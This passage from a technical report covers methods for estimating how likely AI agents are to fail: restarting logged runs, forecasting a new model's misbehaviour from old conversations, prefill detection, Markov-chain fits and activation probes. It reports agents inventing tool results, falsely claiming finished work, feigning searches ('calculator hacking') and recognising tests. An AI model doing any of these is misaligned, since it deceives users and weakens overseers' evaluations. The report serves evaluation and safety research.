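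The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 on five tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with five runs per task and a million tokens per run. Using the tokens for fresh attempts solved the task in 17 of the 25 runs, and restoring snapshots solved it in 6. The lost context may explain part of this gap. In one case that Graviet and Shah inspected, a restored agent used about 190,000 tokens, compared with about 90,000 for a successful fresh attempt. They note that a new agent has to rediscover how the repository works and what the previous agent was trying to do. They also attribute the gap to how the system divided its budget and to the choice of snapshots, some of which preserved a plausible but wrong solution.

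A second experiment shows more clearly that the environment matters. Graviet and Shah built a task in which some of the progress was stored in a database outside the code repository. From the same checkpoint, with 200,000 tokens left, agents on a fully restored machine solved the task in 4 of 5 runs. Agents that received only the saved code changes failed in all 5, as did agents that started over. In the one failed run on a restored machine, the agent had the database but declared the task complete without applying a remaining change to it.

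None of these agents kept the old context, so the experiments can't show how much difference keeping it makes. Measuring that would require restoring one snapshot many times and giving half the continuations the original context and half a fresh one, all with the same remaining budget. The difference between the two failure rates would be the effect of the context at that point.

### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

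Developers about to release a model usually care more about how often it will misbehave across all its conversations than about any particular one. OpenAI's study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated this rate by resampling real ChatGPT conversations.

The researchers drew user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the model then in use. For each message, they cut the conversation off after it and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the reply for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers used the share of replies it flagged to forecast the new model's rate of misbehaviour after release, and later ran the same checks on real traffic.

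The study covers four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and about 1.3 million conversations. The conversations came only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and an automatic process removed identifying details. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, and conversations with attached files.

The study generated only one new reply for each prefix, so it doesn't estimate the failure probability of any individual conversation. If we count a flagged next reply as failure and look no further than that reply, the forecast is the average prefix committor over the sampled conversations. It could miss problems that take several turns to develop, although Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates in early tests.

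Eleven of the behaviours were disallowed content, such as hateful text or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly involved deceiving or obstructing the user, for example by inventing tool results or claiming to have finished work the model hadn't done. The strangest was "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

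The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting uncertain claims as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
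| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues registered forecasts before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved their method and replaced the forecasts after the release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

Across these three models, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some behaviours are always much more common than others. A harder test compares the forecasts with a baseline that assumes no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were closer to the actual rate than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was no better (*p* = 0.66), so the study's main hypothesis failed. The forecasts did better in the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, where they were closer in 8.

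The resampling forecasts also predicted the direction of change well. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's existing test, which covers only disallowed content and uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, rates in the disallowed-content categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Resampling predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and the existing test in 7. Resampling also predicted the rates more accurately in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes, so they don't treat this result as confirmatory.

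The GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong by more than a factor of 1.5 in nine of the 20 categories, and it was too low in all nine (this report's count from the published rates).

### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can miss because the old conversations differ from those the new model will have, or because the test setup differs from the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own deployment. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for its flagged rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate on its own, and *r*(5.4) for its actual rate in use. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

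*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

In the first ratio on the right, only the prefixes change. In the second, the model and the source of the prefixes stay the same, so the ratio mostly measures the difference between the test setup and the real service. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below it, the errors partly cancel.

Differences in the setup caused most of the largest errors. Without these differences, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21, so the differences must account for a factor of at least 8 (calculated here). Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a mismatch between the software they used to generate replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since fixed this mismatch.

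Chance can't explain that miss. If the forecast used all of the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from GPT-5.2, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three flagged replies. A 95% interval around a count of three reaches about nine, or 4.4 per 100,000, still far below 35.2. For other rare behaviours, though, counts this small make the forecasts noisy.

This calculation doesn't account for errors by the checking model. The same checking model produced both the forecast and the later measurement, so the two can agree even if it misses half the misbehaviour.

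Williams and colleagues conclude that the most recent conversations may be the best source of prefixes. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week with one model than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating its instructions to the models during those weeks. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

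Having a model continue its own logged conversations can also test whether an agent is being restarted correctly. An evaluator chooses random points in the agent's logs without looking at how the runs ended, restarts the agent once from each point, and compares the share of continuations that fail with the share of original runs that failed, counting each run once for each point chosen from it. If the restarts are exact, the two shares have the same expected value, because both average the prefix committor over the same points. A difference larger than chance would explain means the restarts are not exact. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are, because a faulty restart can make some runs safer and others more dangerous and still give the right average.

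### Simulating the tools

Restoring the real environment may be impossible, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees.

The simulator had access to the original run, the codebase as it was at the time, a database of past tool calls and their results, and read-only versions of network services. It could actually run some commands on the copied code. A second model then saw one real and one simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them. Guessing would give 50%.

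A realistic simulation may not produce the right failure rate. For example, it might never produce the unusual error message that prompts an agent to look for a dangerous workaround. Comparing failure rates gives more direct evidence than judging realism. When GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real runs.

Giving the simulator access to the original run can bias the estimate for a single prefix. Suppose a server happened to be down in the original run, and the simulator repeats the outage every time. For a prefix that ends before the outage, the estimate should reflect how often such outages really happen, so repeating the outage makes it too high if outages lead to failure. Over many original runs the error tends to average out, because the outages in them occurred at their natural rate.

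### Prefixes the agent would not have written

In a forecast for a new model, an older model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation. Researchers running safety tests often go further, for example by pasting in another model's transcript or editing a run by hand so that the agent seems to have already done something wrong. Text placed in the context as though the model had written it is called a prefill.

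The prefix committor is well defined for a hand-written history, and sampling continuations estimates it correctly. But the agent might almost never produce that history by itself. Suppose a hand-written prefix shows an agent that has already copied an administrator's password, and 60% of continuations fail. If the agent reaches this point in one run in 100,000, this path adds only 0.000006 to its overall failure rate.

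Researchers often want the inserted text to stand in for something the agent would have written, which works only if the agent treats the text as its own. Wang and colleagues tested whether models do this, using harmless questions such as whether they prefer indie games or blockbusters. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered the same way all seven times. They inserted text arguing for the other answer, in the form of unfinished reasoning, the start of an answer or a complete earlier reply, and then asked the model whether someone had tampered with its messages.

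Claude Opus 4.5 recognised about 35% of the insertions in unfinished reasoning or the start of an answer, and 9% of the inserted complete earlier replies. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the researchers let it think before answering, it recognised about 95% of the insertions in its reasoning. Four of the eight models almost never noticed insertions.

For estimating failure probabilities, the model's next actions matter more than what it notices. After inserted reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the position in the text 49% of the time. In about half of those cases, it still said the text was its own. A test that checks only for explicit suspicion would therefore miss much of the effect.

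Whether a model changes course seems to depend more on the choice it appears to have made than on the unfamiliar style of the inserted text. When another model rewrote that text without changing its position, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 5 to 23 in the three Claude models, but the rewriting had no consistent effect on whether any of the eight models changed course. When the text argued against the model's usual answer instead of for it, the odds of changing course were 7 to 32 times higher. This is mildly reassuring about prefixes from an older model with similar habits, but worrying for prefixes in which the agent has done something out of character, which many safety tests need. On questions about ethics and power-seeking, Claude Opus 4.5 departed from inserted reasoning 87% of the time.

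These results concern short answers to simple questions, and the evidence from longer transcripts is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues showed models transcripts of an agent misbehaving, and Claude Opus 4.5 denied having written 88% of them. But they didn't compare this with misbehaviour the model had really produced, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. It could be high, since Claude Opus 4.6 denied having written most of its own successful runs on a set of programming tasks. In a separate test on ordinary conversations with one reply replaced, several models picked out the replacement better than chance when asked, but almost never mentioned it when simply told to continue.

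Claude Opus 4.5's detection rates for inserted text fell to 6% or less after the researchers gave the model that wrote the insertions five of the target's own replies to imitate. Its tendency to change course fell by less, which fits the idea that detection and changing course depend on different cues.

Real conversations are also less likely than artificial tests to make a model suspect it is being tested. In the OpenAI study, a detector classed 5.4% of real GPT-5.2 conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations. The rate for resampled conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one, but there GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, not text written by another model. The forecasts include one test of that case, in which GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations. It reasoned explicitly about being evaluated in 2.7 replies per 100,000, close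 to the 2.2 in real use.

### How each mismatch shifts the estimate

An inexact restart or an unrepresentative set of prefixes can make the estimated failure probability too high or too low. The table gives one example of each mismatch and its effect on the estimate. Most of the examples are invented.

| Mismatch | Example | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing files or databases | The restart omits a saved password that the agent would have misused | Too low |
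| Simulated services | The real server often fails and prompts risky workarounds, but the simulated one never fails | Too low |
| Wrong clock | The agent's login has expired, so it looks for someone else's | Too high |
| Context left out | The new agent never sees the misleading instruction that the old one had read | Too low |
| Context added | A reflection tells the Minesweeper player where a mine is | Too low |
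| Budget reset | An agent two steps from its limit gets 200 more in which to delete something | Too high |
| Different agent software | OpenAI's test setup produced far less calculator hacking than ChatGPT did | Too low |
| Inserted text out of character | The agent abandons a harmful plan that it would have followed if the plan were its own | Too low |
| Hand-picked prefixes | Half the test runs contain a misleading file that is rare in ordinary use | Too high for ordinary use |
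| Old traffic | The prefixes predate a new tool that users will ask the agent to misuse | Too low |

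## Fitting failure probabilities to coarse features of logged runs

An operator may have thousands of logged runs and no way to restart any of them. Two runs will almost never have the same full history. *Back to the Definition* (2026), a paper on training agents, points out that in the worst case, runs of the same task share only the opening prompt.

We can avoid this problem by reducing each step to a label such as "edit", or to a few numbers. A log of 2,000 runs might contain 5,000 edits, and we can count how many of those edits belong to runs that failed.

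### Averaging outcomes or fitting a chain

We can average outcomes in a labelled log to estimate the projected committor, or fit a transition matrix to the log to get the Markov-model committor. Memory in the labels can bias the Markov model, but the model makes better use of scarce data.

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, compared the two approaches on true Markov chains, using temporal-difference learning as the chain-style method. They proved that the percentage reduction in mean squared error from temporal-difference learning depends on trajectory pooling, which is how much paths from different starting points later pass through the same states. The reduction can be very large or zero.

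Suppose 20 of 2,000 runs restore a backup, every run then makes one edit, and 5% of runs fail right after the edit. If nothing before the edit affects whether a run fails, averaging the outcomes of those 20 runs estimates the failure probability after a restore with a standard error of 0.049, about as large as the probability itself. The chain uses all 2,000 outcomes, reducing the standard error to 0.005. The chain has no advantage at "edit", because the run ends at the next step and both methods count the same outcomes.

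Now suppose the runs that restored a backup really fail 7% of the time. The chain still gives about 5%, and more data won't remove the error of 0.02. The direct average has a standard error below 0.02 once about 160 runs have restored a backup, so the chain is more accurate up to that point and less accurate beyond it. If the true rate were 0.40, as after the misleading file, the direct average would typically be closer with only two runs. (These figures are calculated here.)

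A chain can also use runs that haven't finished. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that outcome averaging needs the entire episode, whereas temporal-difference methods can update after each step. The direct average is still safer for a label with many completed visits.

### How TraceToChain fits a chain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) gives the most detailed recipe for fitting a chain to agent logs, a pipeline called TraceToChain. It first turns each logged step into a list of numbers, using simple rules (which tool the agent used, whether it was retrying, what error code came back) or a neural network that encodes the agent's written reasoning.

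The pipeline then groups similar steps into clusters and uses each cluster as a label. It uses Ward clustering, which repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least spread. It tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which measures how much closer steps are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

Next it counts how often each label follows each other label, and adds one to every count:

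*Q*(*i*, *j*) = (*c*(*i*, *j*) + 1) / (*c*(*i*) + *m* + 2).

Here *c*(*i*, *j*) is the number of moves from label *i* to label *j*, *c*(*i*) is the number of visits to *i*, and *m* is the number of labels. The extra 2 is for the two ways a run can end, success and fatal failure. The pipeline estimates their probabilities in the same way.

Let *R*(*i*) be the probability of going straight from label *i* to failure, and *f*(*i*) the probability of eventually failing from there. The one-step rule says that *f* = *Qf* + *R*, so

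*f* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. (Tran-Truong and Le mostly report the probability of success, which comes from the same formula with the success exits in place of *R*.) Each entry of (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one label for a chain that starts at another, so the formula multiplies visits by the risk per visit and adds up the results.

An invented example has two labels, "edit" and "test". From "edit", the agent edits again with probability 0.20, tests with probability 0.70, succeeds with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. From "test", it goes back to editing with probability 0.50, succeeds with probability 0.48 and fails with probability 0.02. A chain that starts at "edit" makes an average of 2.22 visits to "edit", including the starting one, and 1.56 to "test". Its failure probability is 2.22 × 0.01 + 1.56 × 0.02, or 0.053.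 A chain that starts at "test" fails with probability 0.047.

Adding one to each count changes the estimate most for labels with few visits. In one of Tran-Truong and Le's examples, the label "wait" has an estimated probability of exiting to success of 0.057, with a 95% interval from 0.007 to 0.153. These numbers are consistent with one success in 27 visits, for which the unsmoothed estimate would be 0.037 (calculated here from their formula). The intervals for individual transitions are also wide, typically about 0.11, so a log of this size can't measure an exit probability of one in a thousand.

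Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fit a similar chain to written reasoning. They sort reasoning steps into five clusters and find regular paths between them, such as from describing a scenario to evaluating the options to giving an answer. But they don't test whether a first-order chain is adequate. Their chain also has no failure state, so it doesn't give a committor.

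### What TraceToChain's tests can detect

TraceToChain accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests. The order test compares the chain with a second-order one, in which the next label depends on the last two. It uses the Akaike information criterion, which balances a model's fit against its number of free parameters. The criterion favours the second-order chain only if that chain raises the log-likelihood by more than the number of parameters it adds.

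The first-passage test compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the distribution the chain predicts, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. The chain passes if the *p*-value is above 0.05.

Tran-Truong and Le tried both tests on simulated logs. Both tests accepted the first-order fit for all 30 logs from a first-order chain. For 15 logs from a second-order chain, the order test rejected the first-order fit every time, but the timing test never did. A first-order fit can therefore reproduce how long successful runs take even when the process that generated them has strong memory.

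The main validation used 400 simulated runs for each of seven agent frameworks, such as ReAct and AutoGPT. The researchers generated the runs from absorbing chains (chains that stop at an end state) modelled on a public taxonomy of agent failures, and added noise to the features. They fitted a chain to half the runs and used it to predict what share of the other half would succeed within any given number of steps. Each framework's largest error was between 0.018 and 0.053, with a median of 0.048, and the smallest KS *p*-value was 0.78.

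Those errors are about as large as chance alone would produce. If half the runs succeed, the success rates of two random sets of 200 differ with a standard error of 0.05. So the pipeline recovers a chain when the runs come from one, but no language model produced these runs. Tran-Truong and Le say the result doesn't prove that real agent logs are Markovian. They leave raw runs from SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and τ-bench (conversations with simulated customers) for future work, because those logs first need stable step-level features.

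A fitted chain could score perfectly on real logs and still give the wrong committor at an intermediate label. The timing test uses only successful runs, and the success curve describes runs from their start, where a fitted chain gets the overall success rate right regardless of its memory. In the misleading-file example, every run has two labelled steps, so the chain predicts the timing and the success curve exactly, but its committor after the misleading file is too low by a factor of eight.

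The order test can detect this kind of memory if it has enough data. With 200 runs of that example, the second-order chain would raise the log-likelihood by about 16, which is less than the 24 parameters it adds if we count every possible pair of the three labels. TraceToChain would therefore accept the faulty chain. Rejecting it would take around 300 runs, or 1,500 if the log used five labels (calculated here). If the agent alternates between editing and testing for twenty steps after reading the file, the last two labels no longer show which file it read, so no amount of data would help this test.

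### Runs that meet at the same web page

A better label might be the exact state of the environment. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026) built ten websites, including a shop, a mail client and a code repository, with 1,800 tasks. Each site records its state after every action. The state covers the agent's position in the interface (the page, search terms, filters and open windows) and the details it has revealed about each item. The same action in the same state always has the same result.

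This lets the researchers line up a successful and a failed run of the same task wherever they reached the same state. They call the last shared state before the runs part the bifurcation point, and they distinguish three ways of going wrong there:

- The failed run takes a different action, and neither run is ready to finish. Most often the agent opens the wrong item's page, which accounts for 33% to 79% of these cases, depending on the agent.
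- The successful run finishes but the failed one carries on. OpenAI's agent spent 64% of its extra actions opening more item pages, while two smaller agents, GUI-Owl and Fara, spent 48% of theirs moving around the site.
- The failed run finishes too early. The three smallest agents had skipped a search in 10% to 16% of the steps they left out, compared with 1% to 3% for the two strongest.

These comparisons show how agents act differently at a shared state, but that state describes the website and leaves out part of the agent's history. At each turn, the agent also receives the earlier conversation, and five of the six agents keep three to five recent screenshots. Two agents on the same page may have revealed the same details in a different order, so a price can still appear in one agent's screenshots but not in the other's. They may also have used different numbers of the 50 turns allowed.

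A shopping example in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025) shows the difference within a single run. The agent opens the second item on a results page, finds that it's wrong, returns to the page and opens the first item, which is right. The paper's training method pools both visits to the page as one state. The website is in the same state each time, but on the second visit the agent has a good reason to avoid the second item. *Graph-Enhanced Policy Optimization in LLM Agent Training* (2025) treats such matches as a source of bias in the estimated value of an action. If the bias has the opposite sign to the true value and is larger in magnitude, training penalises a correct action.

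The two runs may come from different agents. Chung and colleagues ran three of the six agents at temperature 0, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, so the successful run used for comparison presumably often came from a different agent. A strong agent and a weak one can have very different failure probabilities on the same page before either makes a mistake.

The place where runs diverge isn't necessarily where the failure probability rose. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested a similar assumption, that the chance of success falls at the first apparent mistake. They had four leading language models name the step with the first mistake in 107 failed runs by two agents on software repairs, then estimated the chance of success by restarting the agents from reconstructed states around that step. For 66% of the named steps,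 the chance of success didn't fall. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. An apparent mistake can be a symptom of a run that was already lost, or a slip that the agent would normally repair. A flag for "a judge saw an error here" may still help to predict failure, but its predictive value has to be checked against outcomes, like that of any other feature.

### When less of the trace predicts better

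Coarse features can be numbers as well as labels. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) predict wrong answers from how uncertain a model was about each token it wrote. Their five measures of uncertainty include entropy, which is high when many next tokens were plausible, and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They take the mean and maximum of each measure, which gives ten features. They compute these features over the first 128 tokens of a reasoning trace, then the first 256, and so on up to 2,048, and compare them with the same features over the full trace.

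Thoria and colleagues score predictions by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a classifier finds most failures with few false alarms. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and task, an early window scored higher than the full trace. They call these "committed" failures, because they think the model settles on a wrong path early and what follows is noise. In the other nine, the full trace did as well or better, apart from three differences too small to matter. They call this pattern "persistent uncertainty".

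The clearest published case is Gemma-4 31B on programming problems, where the score was 0.430 with the first 256 tokens and 0.374 with the whole trace, a difference of 0.056 (95% interval 0.015 to 0.105). Most differences were much smaller. The average over the 14 combinations was 0.013, and few of the individual intervals exclude zero.

Even this average is probably too high, because the researchers chose each combination's best window from the same data they used to measure its advantage. They also report that all 14 committed combinations have a positive difference, as predicted, but a combination could only count as committed if its difference was positive.

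If the effect is real in some cases, it's because taking a mean or a maximum over the full trace loses information about the outcome. The full trace contains the early window, so a predictor with access to every token could ignore the later ones and do at least as well. Suppose the average entropy over the first 256 tokens is 0.8 in failing traces and 0.4 in successful ones, and the average over the next 1,744 is 0.3 in both. The two groups then differ by 0.4 in the early window but only by about 0.05 over the full trace. A maximum can also lose the early signal, since a later peak can replace the early one that mattered.

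The obvious fix is to keep the early features and add separate ones for later parts of the trace. This can't hurt with enough data, but some of these combinations had only a few dozen failures, and adding features can make a classifier trained on so few worse. The equivalent for an agent is to record the error rate over the first ten steps and the last ten, as well as over the whole run.

The result also doesn't show that the outcome was settled at the best window, which would require sampling continuations from the end of that window. On graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 complete resampled answers predicted failure with a score of about 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the uncertainty features from one answer. Thoria and colleagues say their method needs moderate failure rates, so it hasn't been shown to work for the rare failures that matter most in safety.

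### Adding history to the features

If a label pools histories with different failure probabilities, we can split the label by a feature of the history. The table lists four candidate features, with invented groupings.

| Feature | Histories it separates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Number of visits to this label (one, two, more) | A first edit and the fifth attempt at the same edit | Three times as many states |
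| Past errors (yes or no) | A clean context and one that contains failed attempts | Twice as many states |
| Unresolved instructions (yes or no) | Runs where a prohibition still applies and runs without one | Twice as many states, and someone or some model must read every transcript |
| Elapsed steps (four bands) | Runs with plenty of budget and runs about to stop | Four times as many states |

With ten labels, using all four features gives 10 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 480 states. If 2,000 runs have 20 steps each, a state gets 83 visits on average. At a failure rate of 2%, fewer than two of those visits belong to failed runs, and several may come from the same run and so share an outcome. Sparse data affects a chain more than a direct average, because fitting a chain also requires estimating every transition. The number of free parameters rises from 110 to as many as 230,000, though many of those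 transitions are impossible (elapsed steps never go down, for example).

Elapsed steps are the easiest feature to record and should usually come first, since they also indicate the remaining budget. Unresolved instructions may matter more for safety, but they are harder to extract. If the model that reads the transcripts misses a third of these instructions, some runs that have them will be grouped with the runs that don't, and the measured difference in failure rate between the groups will shrink.

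The evidence that past errors make later failure more likely is weaker than one might expect. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) argues that failed attempts left in the context make the next attempt more likely to fail. Its main evidence comes from a coding system that solved 76.1% of problems on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent and every problem had the same chance of success, the second figure would be 98.6%. Yang's model matches the actual figure by lowering the success rate after a failure to 11.3%, but it was bound to fit because it has one adjustable parameter and only one figure to match.

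Differences in difficulty between problems would explain the same figures. If the system always solves 69% of problems, solves 14% half the time and never solves the rest, it also gets 76% at the first attempt and 81% within three (calculated here), even if old attempts do no harm. Yang reports an even larger shortfall for another system that started each attempt afresh, and attributes it to difficulty. An error flag can still improve predictions if it marks the harder problems, but then clearing the context wouldn't make the agent safer.

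Every feature must also be known at the time of prediction. For example, a run's total length may predict failure well in finished logs, but it is not known until the run ends.

A compromise between coarse and fine groups is to use detailed history only where there is enough data. *A^2Agent* (2026) does this for agents that search a code repository. It compares steps that share the same preceding actions, at several depths of history, and compares whole runs when every group is too small. The agents' tools only read files that never change, so the same actions always return the same results. That guarantee would be weaker with tools that can change things.

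A similar approach works for failure probabilities. Instead of switching abruptly from the fine group to the coarse one, we can blend them:

estimate = (failures in the fine group + *k* × coarse failure rate) / (visits in the fine group + *k*).

The number *k* sets how many visits the coarse rate counts for. With *k* = 20 and a coarse rate of 0.05, a group with 3 failures in 8 visits gets 0.14 instead of 0.375, and one with 30 failures in 80 visits gets 0.31. A reasonable way to choose *k* is to hold out some runs and see which value predicts them best. The formula gives the coarse rate less weight as visits increase, whereas the weights that He and colleagues use to mix their groups depend only on how many past states match. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* notes that under pure group comparison, a step with no match gets no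 training signal. With the blended formula, a state with a single visit stays near the coarse rate.

Logistic regression needs even fewer parameters, only 17 coefficients for the 480 states, because it gives each feature its own effect on the log-odds of failure. It therefore assumes that a past error raises the log-odds by the same amount at every label. If past errors matter only when the agent is about to edit files, the regression will spread their effect over steps where they are harmless, unless we add a term for that combination.

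### When a coarse estimate is enough

A coarse estimate can be exactly right for the many questions that are about averages. If 4.9% of past edits belonged to runs that failed, and the agent, its software and the mix of tasks stay the same, we should expect about 490 of the next 10,000 edits to belong to failing runs. That estimate is enough to plan how many reviewers to hire. Coarse estimates can also show which label deserves attention first, if the remedy would apply to every run with that label.

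A model with fewer states can make better use of limited data, as Vilsmeier and colleagues conclude for transplant patients.

We can fairly compare two versions of an agent by their overall failure rates on the same set of tasks, because both start from the same histories. Comparing their failure rates at "edit" may be unfair, because they may reach that point with different histories. For example, if the new version notices most misleading files and stops, the runs that reach "edit" will be safer on average. To find out whether the editing itself has changed, we would have to give both versions the same histories just before the edit.

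A coarse estimate is least useful for deciding whether to stop a particular run, because the 4.9% at "edit" averages over runs with a 1% chance of failure and runs with a 40% chance. Stopping every run at "edit" may be reasonable if doing so does little harm, but otherwise the operator needs more information about the run than its label.

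## Predicting failure from model activations

The model's activations during an edit may show whether the agent has read a misleading file, which the label "edit" doesn't show. An activation probe uses them to predict the run's outcome. Fitting the probe requires access to the model's internals and a set of finished runs, but doesn't require restarting any runs.

### How a probe becomes a committor estimate

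The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a layer of the model and a fixed point in the run, such as the last token of the agent's third action.
2. Record the activation vector there in many runs.
3. Label each vector 1 if its run went on to fail and 0 otherwise.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts the label from the vector.
5. Check its predictions on new tasks. About 20% of the runs with predictions near 0.2 should fail.

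The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each of the vector's few thousand numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.

The loss used in step 4 determines what that number means. With either squared or logarithmic loss, the best possible output is the projected committor, E[*q*(*h*) | *a*] for an activation *a*. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove this for probes trained at every step of a reasoning trace. They also prove that this output equals the probability of the outcome given the prefix only if the activations keep everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. They didn't test that condition, and a single activation vector may not meet it, since later tokens also depend on the cache.

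The target is specific to one model and one mix of tasks, as is the failure rate at "edit". A real probe only approximates the target, because a weighted sum may be too simple to match it and there may be too few training runs.

The new tasks in step 5 have to use problems that don't appear in the training data. When Subhnil and colleagues split their data by trace instead of by problem, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with some training trace. The probe's overall accuracy hardly changed, but one difference between two kinds of failure was 8.5 percentage points instead of 3.7.

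### Stopping agents that are likely to fail

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used probes to stop agents early and save computation. They tested three small models in WebShop and in TextCraft, a text game in which the agent crafts an item by following recipes. Each model did 800 runs in each environment, with eight runs on each of 100 TextCraft tasks and four on each of 200 WebShop tasks. A round is one action and the environment's response, and runs could last up to 20 rounds in TextCraft and 10 in WebShop.

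For each of the first six rounds, a separate logistic regression was trained to predict failure from the activation at the last token of the agent's action. AUC measures how well each regression ranks runs. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

In TextCraft, the probe's AUC at round 1 was already 0.86 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.81 for Qwen3-1.7B. In WebShop, the AUC for Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.591 at round 1 to 0.896 at round 3 and later passed 0.92. For Llama-3.2-3B in WebShop, the probe was not very informative until after round 2.

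The stopping rule ends a run if its score exceeds a threshold at any of the six rounds. Ruan and colleagues set the thresholds so that a chosen share, such as 90%, of the runs that would have succeeded continue past all six checks. The table gives the share of generated tokens that the rule saved.

| Environment | Model | Saved when 90% of successes survive | Saved when 95% survive |
|---|---|---|---|
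| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% |
| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% |
| TextCraft | Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| WebShop | Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% |

Controlling each check separately wouldn't control how many successful runs the checks stop together. Two checks that each pass 98% of successful runs will together pass 98% if they stop the same runs, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore used one set of tasks to calibrate thresholds, a second to choose among 46,656 combinations of strictness levels, and a third to test the result. Over 20 random splits, the average share of successful runs that passed the checks was within 2.4 percentage points of the target in every configuration. Individual splits were less reliable: in TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B,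 up to 12 of the 20 missed the target, or up to 4 with a two-point safety margin.

For a firm guarantee, they propose freezing the rule and testing it on new runs. If the rule stops none of *n* new successful runs, the 95% lower confidence bound on the true share of successful runs it lets continue is 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. With 114 successes, the bound is 97.4%. Showing that the share is at least 99% takes 299 successes if the rule stops none of them, or 473 (calculated here) if it stops one.

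This guarantee concerns the runs that would have succeeded, and it doesn't give the probability that a stopped run would have failed. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 runs would succeed, and the rule stops 50 of these along with 300 that would fail. The rule keeps 90% of the successes, and one in seven of the stopped runs would have succeeded. If only 100 of the 1,000 would succeed, and the rule stops 10 of these along with 540 that would fail, it still keeps 90% of the successes, but only one in 55 of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

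### The runs that are still active

The AUC at round 3 is computed only on runs that reach round 3. Over a third of the runs in the study by Ruan and colleagues ended within two rounds, mostly in TextCraft, so the AUCs at successive rounds are computed on different sets of runs.

The AUC can rise even if no score changes. In an invented example with 100 runs, 10 score 0.2 and all succeed, 10 score 0.8 and all fail, and 80 score 0.5 and half of them fail. The AUC is 0.68. If the 80 runs that score 0.5 end at round 2, the AUC at round 3 is 1. The AUC could instead fall if the runs that end early are the easiest to classify.

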